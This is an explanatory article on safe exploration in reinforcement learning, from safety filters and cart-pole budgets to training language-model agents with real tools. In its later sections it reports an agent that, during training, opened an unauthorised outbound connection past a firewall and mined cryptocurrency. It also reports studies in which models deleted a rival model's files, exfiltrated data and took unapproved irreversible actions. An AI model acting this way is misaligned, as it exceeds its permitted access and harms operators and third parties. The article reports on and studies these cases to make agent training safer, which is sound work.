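For a rare disaster, the engineer may have only a record of trials in which nothing went wrong. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this record a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,  so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean trials, the engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean trials. One in a million takes about 3 million, which at two minutes per trial is more than 11 years of continuous testing.

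A good policy can also fail the test. A policy that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. After one failure, the engineer needs about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000, the 3,000-trial test will cause three disasters on average.

The rule also assumes that the policy and the machine stay the same throughout the test. A learner that changes its policy after every trial never collects 3,000 trials of any one policy. Combining evidence across policies requires an assumption about how their behaviour is related, such as the smoothness assumed in SafeOpt. A safety filter based on the rig's measured stopping distance does not require that many trials of one policy, as long as the brakes keep working as measured.

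### Filters that speed up learning

A filter can save trials by removing experience that teaches the learner little. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested this in *Safety Filtering While Training*, using PPO on a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone. The drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight, making 50 decisions a second and earning at most 1 point for each, for a maximum of 250. The limits on its position were 5% tighter than the path, so following the path exactly would break them.

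Before each action, the filter used a model of the drone to look for a 20-step plan that stayed within the limits and ended in a state where a simple controller could keep the drone safe. If it found none, it changed the action as little as possible. The researchers also penalised the learner for each correction, in proportion to the square of the correction's size, and started episodes only from states where the filter could find a safe plan. They trained each version with five random seeds.

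Versions with the filter and the safe starting states reached 80% of their final score ten times faster than ordinary PPO and needed only 40% as many interactions to pass a score of 200. PPO penalized for breaking the limits is a fairer comparison. The fastest filtered learner needed about 56% as many interactions to pass 200 as the fastest penalized version.

The full results show what the filter improved and what it cost. The scores in the first row are for policies flown with the filter on, however they were trained:

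| | Ordinary PPO | PPO with its best penalty for violations | PPO trained with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the filter on | 200.2 | 210.3 | 214.1 |
| Score with the filter off | 222.1 | 222.2 | 31.2 |
| Training steps that broke a limit | 82.8% | 67.0% | 0.22% |
| Computing time per training step | 2.3 ms | 2.8 ms | 11.6 ms |

The remaining 0.22% of violations happened because the researchers let the filter exceed the limits slightly when it could not find a plan. The improvement in the final score is small compared with the variation in scores, which was about 14 points. The large drop with the filter off means this policy had learned to rely on corrections. A penalty ten times as heavy raised the unfiltered score to 210.7, but all policies still broke the limits without the filter.

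Needing fewer interactions did not reduce computing time. When each step takes five times as long, a learner that needs 40% as many steps takes about twice as long to reach the same score. On a physical drone, however, each step lasts 20 milliseconds whether or not the filter is running, so 11.6 milliseconds of computing could fit within it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a real Crazyflie, but with policies trained in simulation, so the experiment did not measure a saving in real trials.

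Ordinary PPO also lacked information that the filter had. The filter used the drone's equations of motion and a limit on their error. The researchers had measured that limit by taking random actions from random states, which on a physical drone would add dangerous real trials. The experiment shows that a learner with an accurate model can save trials by using it in a filter, but not whether caution saves trials without such a model.

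*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests a safety filter on two tasks with a simulated car and shows that the benefit depends on the task. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback policy and allows the action only if the car can still come to a safe stop. No violations occurred in any of the five runs on either task. When the car had to drive fast along a circle inside a square wall, the filter made learning much faster and the final policy better. When it had to reach a goal among pillars, the filter made little difference to learning speed. Driving fast near a wall leads to many crashes, so the filter removed a lot of useless experience, while the direct route to the goal was often clear anyway.

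The step counts in these experiments exclude the training of the fallback in a simulator. That training is worthwhile if many tasks use the same filter, but for a single task, leaving it out of the count overstates the saving.

### Filters and safe sets that hold learning back

Safety filters can make exploration arbitrarily bad, according to As and colleagues. However, Oh and colleagues prove that filtering need not reduce the performance a learner eventually reaches. The two claims are compatible because the proof assumes a perfect filter, which overrides an action only if it could lead to a state from which safety is no longer certain. Such a filter never changes the actions of a safe policy, so the best safe policy remains available, but a filter that forbids more than necessary may block it. The theorem also gives no limit on the number of trials needed to reach that performance.

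Safety filters are imperfect in practice. Oh and colleagues also tested a neural network that estimates whether a state is safe without simulating the fallback. It allowed some violations, though fewer than learning without a filter. On the circle task, the policy trained with this network did no better than one trained without a filter, and clearly worse than one trained with the filter that simulates the fallback.

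Adding a filter only after training can also lower performance. In the drone experiment, ordinary PPO's score fell from 222.1 to 200.2 with the filter on, partly because the policy kept producing actions that the filter rejected. Training with a very heavy penalty for corrections gave a similarly low score of 202.4, compared with 214.1 for the best setting.

A learner that starts with a small set of safe policies can get stuck within it, even without a filter. Suppose the cart-pole rig starts with policies that keep the cart within 1 unit of the centre, but the best policy sometimes moves it 1.8 units away to catch a falling pole. If the learner always picks the most rewarding policy it can prove safe, it may stay near the centre and never collect the data needed to show that moving 1.8 units is safe. ActSafe and SOOPER counter this by exploring where their models are uncertain, although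 those trials may earn less reward.

The region a learner is allowed to explore can still grow slowly, as it did for Dyna-SAuR on the Walker task. Caution can also lower the final policy's score, as it did for PPO-Lagrangian in CRAX, but a lower score is a separate issue from the number of trials.

### A budget for the cart-pole rig

A worked budget shows how these effects combine. An engineer wants a better controller for the cart-pole rig and compares three plans. All the numbers are invented:

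- **The rig.** A trial takes 2 minutes, including the reset. A failure means hitting a steel stop, and each repair takes 4 hours. Trials are independent.
- **Direct trials.** Evolution finds a good enough policy after 20 generations of 50 candidates, with one trial per candidate. On average, 10% of these trials end in a collision. Computing time is negligible.
- **Screened trials.** The engineer first records 100 trials of the present controller, which hits a stop once in 1,000 trials. In each of 20 rounds, a computer spends 5 minutes training a surrogate and evolving policies on it, and the best five policies get a real trial. Of these trials, 4% end in a collision. The final policy is as good as with direct trials.
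- **Screened trials with a fallback.** The present controller takes over when an ensemble of five models predicts danger, which prevents 90% of the collisions that screening lets through. The ensemble takes 25 minutes of computing per round. Interrupted trials provide less useful data, so the search needs 30 rounds instead of 20.
- **Waiting.** The rig stands idle during computing and repairs, so all the times add up.

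| | Direct | Screened | Screened with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real trials | 1,000 | 200 | 250 |
| Expected collisions | 100 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Hours of trials | 33 | 7 | 8 |
| Hours of repairs | 400 | 16 | 3 |
| Hours of computing | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Total hours | 433 | 25 | 24 |
| Chance of no collision at all | Practically zero | 1.5% | 50% |

Screening reduces the expected collisions from 100 to about 4, mostly because the search runs a tenth as many candidates. The collision rate per candidate also falls by a factor of 2.5. In its cart-pole experiment, ESP saved an even larger share of real trials.

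The fallback adds 50 trials and about 11 hours of computing, and it prevents 3.4 collisions. It saves time overall only if a repair takes more than about 3.7 hours. If the fallback prevented half of the remaining collisions instead of 90%, we would expect 3.1 collisions and the plan would take 33 hours, longer than screening alone.

If one collision would destroy the rig, none of these plans is good enough. With the fallback, the rig still has only an even chance of surviving. The 100 trials of the present controller alone carry a 10% chance of a collision.

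The budget also leaves out the final test. Under every plan, the engineer needs about 3,000 more trials without a stop, or 100 hours, to show by the 3/n rule that the new policy hits a stop less than once in 1,000 trials. That brings the totals to 4,000, 3,200 and 3,250 trials. Screening then saves 20% of the trials instead of 80%, unless the engineer can establish the policy's safety in some other way.

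## What changes when the learner is a language model with real tools?

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to run code, browse websites and call online services. Like the cart-pole agent, the model learns by trying actions, but its mistakes can delete files, spend money or reach computers outside the training system. Developers can make most of these mistakes harmless by giving the model a disposable computer to practise on. The main remaining dangers are actions that affect anything outside that computer and harms that nobody thought to measure.

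### How a language model explores

A language model's policy is a set of probabilities for the next piece of text. An action is a stretch of text, such as a command, and the state is the conversation so far and the condition of the computer. In a common form of training, the model attempts the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes the text of the better attempts more likely. The model explores by sampling text from its probabilities, much as a policy trained with PPO samples its actions.

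The score often depends only on the final result. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a program. Four pass the tests and score 1, and the others score 0. One of the passing attempts also deletes a folder of backups. That attempt scores 0.5 above the average, so the update makes everything in it more likely, including the deletion.

In *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, a survey of how developers improve such agents, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a similar example, in which an agent deletes system files to free up space. They also point out that resetting the episode can't undo some actions on a command line or a cloud service. Moldovan and Abbeel raised the same problem about physical machines.

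### What carries over from robotics

Cost budgets, filters and surrogates all have counterparts for language models, but two assumptions behind them are much weaker.

When similar actions have similar effects, one safe push on a cart is evidence about similar pushes. Commands lack this smoothness. "Delete the folder" and "delete the folder above" differ by one word, but the second may destroy a whole project. There are also too many commands to check, since a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of just 20 fragments.

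The other assumption is that the designer can say what counts as harm. On the cart-pole rig, a short list covers nearly every harm: overheating, hitting a stop, and perhaps wearing out a bearing. An agent with a command line could corrupt data, leak a password, fill a disk or contact a stranger, and a cost signal misses any harm the designer didn't list.

Trials with language models are easier to isolate than trials on physical equipment. If a trial damages a virtual computer, a program can discard it and start another, whereas a technician may need hours to repair a rig. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves and restores an agent's environment, so the agent can try several plans from the same starting point and undo unwanted changes. But restoring a saved computer does not undo emails or payments the agent has already sent.

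When trials are easy to run, developers also run more of them. If an agent does something dangerous in one episode out of 100,000, a developer who runs a million episodes should expect it to happen about ten times.

### The ROME incident

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an open-source language model for programming and other computer tasks. ROME's developers built a system that runs each task in its own *sandbox*, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and networks.

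The cloud provider's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers used to train an agent, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the alert times with the training records, the suspicious traffic consistently matched particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs of those episodes showed that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic.

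In the most striking case, the agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, of a kind that can bypass a firewall's controls on incoming traffic. It also used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in any prompt or required for the tasks.

The matching times and logs are good evidence that the agent caused the traffic, and weaker evidence of why it did. The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but its account of the incident doesn't give the number of episodes involved or compare the model with an earlier version. Reinforcement learning may have made these actions more likely, or it may only have given the model many chances to take them.

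In response, the team sorted the problems in its logs into three groups: harmful actions, breaches of human-set limits, and behaviour that people could not trust or audit. It then built training tasks with hidden hazards in the instructions, the code or the tools. In one editing task, for example, the agent could take a shortcut by changing protected system files. The team generated examples of safe behaviour on these tasks and added them to later training. The account gives no figure for how much this helped. Even if the training worked well, the sandbox would have to stop any hazard that the new examples did not cover.

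The first warning came from the firewall rather than the training curves, so a developer who watched only the reward could have missed the incident.

### Loose sandboxes

Some developers isolate their models much less carefully. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed in *The Missing Half* that several open-source projects for training models to write code use no sandbox at all. They don't say how many projects they examined, so it's unclear how common this is. They also found that some sandboxes allow access to the network and local files by default. Developers may loosen the restrictions further when a task needs outside tools. Even a strict sandbox may not stop a program from using up memory or disk space and crashing the training run.

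The same researchers tested whether models would write harmful code during training. The models solved ordinary programming problems under system prompts that gave them a possible motive to cause harm. In one scenario, a rival model was about to replace the work of one of the developers, and the model being trained added code to delete the rival's files. When the prompts gave only such background, without suggesting any harmful action, Llama 3.1 8B behaved harmfully at least once in 74.4% of training runs. Most of the other models did so in 20% to 30% of runs.

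Two small reasoning models at first seemed much safer, at 3.3% and 5.8%. When the researchers instead put the same background information in a file, in a folder the models had to search to find their programming problem, the figures rose to 84.2% and 69.2%.

The researchers designed the prompts to bring out harmful behaviour, so these numbers are not accident rates for ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues expect such behaviour to be sporadic under current practice. A longer test on one scenario is more informative about learning. In that test, the researchers explicitly instructed the model to send out sensitive data but rewarded it only for solving the programming problem. The model scored badly when it tried to comply, because it tended to write the harmful code instead of a solution, so the share of harmful attempts fell quickly, though not to zero. A model that could write the harmful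 code and also solve the problem might not have lost any reward. When the researchers added a reward for following instructions, the share of harmful attempts rose.

### Copies, mock services and imitation tools

One of the two main ways developers can avoid using real services is to program copies of them. ROME's developers used real product catalogues to build an imitation shop where the agent could search, compare and place orders. They also built simulated file systems and billing systems. A programmed copy keeps track of its own state, so a cancelled order stays cancelled, but a person or a program has to write each copy.

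The other is to have a second language model play the part of the tools. It reads a tool's description and the agent's request, then writes a plausible reply. This is a surrogate model of the next-state kind, and *CM2* (2026) calls simulation by language models the dominant approach to training agents on tools. *ParaAgent* (2026) explains that real services are impractical for training because of their cost, instability and privacy risks. Its simulator works in three parts:

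1. Fixed rules check that the requested tool exists and that the request has the right form.
2. A language model trained on 241,949 real requests and replies writes the response.
3. A store of real and simulated responses supplies repeated answers without running the model again.

*PhGPO* (2026) also trains with simulated tools, partly to avoid side effects on outside systems. Its simulator receives only a shortened history of recent calls. A simulator with that limit could still list a file that the agent deleted many steps earlier.

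*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) goes further and needs only a list of tools and one free model with 8 billion parameters. That model generates the tasks, simulates the user and the tools, and grades the result. The method is cheap and performed well, but if the model has a tool's behavior wrong, the same mistake can affect both the simulated reply and the grade.

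*SynthTools* (2025) measured how often a simulator of this kind responds correctly. An automatic checker judged 94% of responses correct in one set of results and 86.2% in another that separated the calls by type. Errors accumulate over a long task, and if they were independent, an episode of 20 calls would have a 29% chance of containing no errors at 94% accuracy and a 5% chance at 86.2%.

The simulator's most common error, 58.3% of the total, was rejecting valid requests, which can hide danger. If it wrongly rejects a command to delete a file, the agent gets no sign that the command is harmful, but a real computer would carry it out.

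### ToolEmu and the training that relies on it

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests agents for risky behaviour by using a language model to imitate their tools. In each of its 144 tasks, the agent reads an instruction and a description of its tools. At each step it chooses a tool and an input, and the language model writes the tool's reply. When the agent declares the task finished, another model grades the whole run for safety and helpfulness, using a list of possible risks that the agent never sees.

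Most of the requests in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) are legitimate but leave something out. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient without saying how much larger. One model found the patient's latest order, guessed a new dose and entered it. A version trained for safety asked the user for the dose instead.

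To train the safer version, Plaut ran 27 models on all the tasks, recording 3,888 runs, and then trained four models to prefer the higher-scoring runs. The agents explored only inside ToolEmu, so a wrong dose harmed nobody. Before this training, all the open-weight models scored poorly on safety, between 1.2 and 1.8 out of 3 with one of the graders, while GPT-5 scored 2.6.

About 84% of the safety gain remained after a second round of training for helpfulness alone. But safer models were less helpful, and training for both goals together did not remove the trade-off. Some recorded runs did score well on both.

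Plaut found that the scores changed little when a different capable model simulated the tools. This makes it less likely that the results depend on the quirks of one simulator. It doesn't show that the simulated replies match those of real hospital software, because different language models can share the same wrong assumptions. The tests used new tasks but the same simulator, so they also don't show how the trained models would behave with real tools.

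### From logs to live systems

An agent that does well in simulation eventually has to use real services. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends giving it access in stages. The example is an agent that fills in forms and changes accounts on the web:

| Stage | What the agent may use | Irreversible actions | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
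| Imitating good examples | Logs | None | No |
| Learning which actions to prefer | Logs | None | No |
| Reinforcement learning | A sandbox or mock service | None | No |
| Final testing | Dry runs, which change nothing real | None | Perhaps |
| Live use | The real system | Only within limits on scope and rate | For risky actions |

In the third stage, the agent needs somewhere safe to make fresh attempts, because the standard updates, like PPO's, are on-policy and logs are not enough for them. Verma also advises scoring whether the agent entered the right values and reached the right result. If the score checks only that a form went through, the agent can learn to submit incorrect forms.

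The sequence is one practitioner's advice, not the result of a controlled experiment, but it follows from the way these agents learn. An agent that explores on a live site could, in Verma's words, "fire an irreversible action ten thousand times at 3 a.m." The stages don't remove all the risk from the first live trials, because a dry run shows which action the agent would take first, but not how the real system would respond or what the agent would do next.

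### Teaching an agent which actions are final

Human confirmation works only if someone or something recognises the risky actions. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) label every tool in a simulated office according to whether it only calculates, reads information, makes a change that the agent can correct later, or does something irreversible. They count sending an email as irreversible because the recipient may already have read it. An automatic checker then replays each run and looks for irreversible actions that the user did not approve first.

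Researchers trained a small language model on correct examples, without reinforcement learning. Before training, it took 94 unapproved irreversible actions in 498 office tasks, and afterwards it took none. They then tested it in an online shop with tools it had never seen. The original model made 7 unapproved purchases, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks, while two trained versions made 24 and 37. Training had made the model more willing to act, but its habit of asking first seemed tied to the names of the office tools.

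Adding the labels to the tool descriptions and varying the tools' names in training reduced the number of unapproved actions only from 24 to 19. In another version, which learned to decline requests when none of its tools fitted, the number rose to 64. A version trained on pairs of good and bad actions took only 5 unapproved actions, but it completed 67% of the shop tasks, compared with 84% for a version that had the same amount of extra training without the bad examples.

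Three other small models showed the same pattern, so an agent that behaves perfectly with familiar tools may still be unsafe with new ones. Enforcing the labels outside the model is more dependable, using a filter that holds back every irreversible action until a person approves it. Such a filter is only as reliable as the labels. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, already lets services mark a tool as destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych note that these marks are only advisory and cite a survey of 98,291 tools that found them too coarse to show what a call does.
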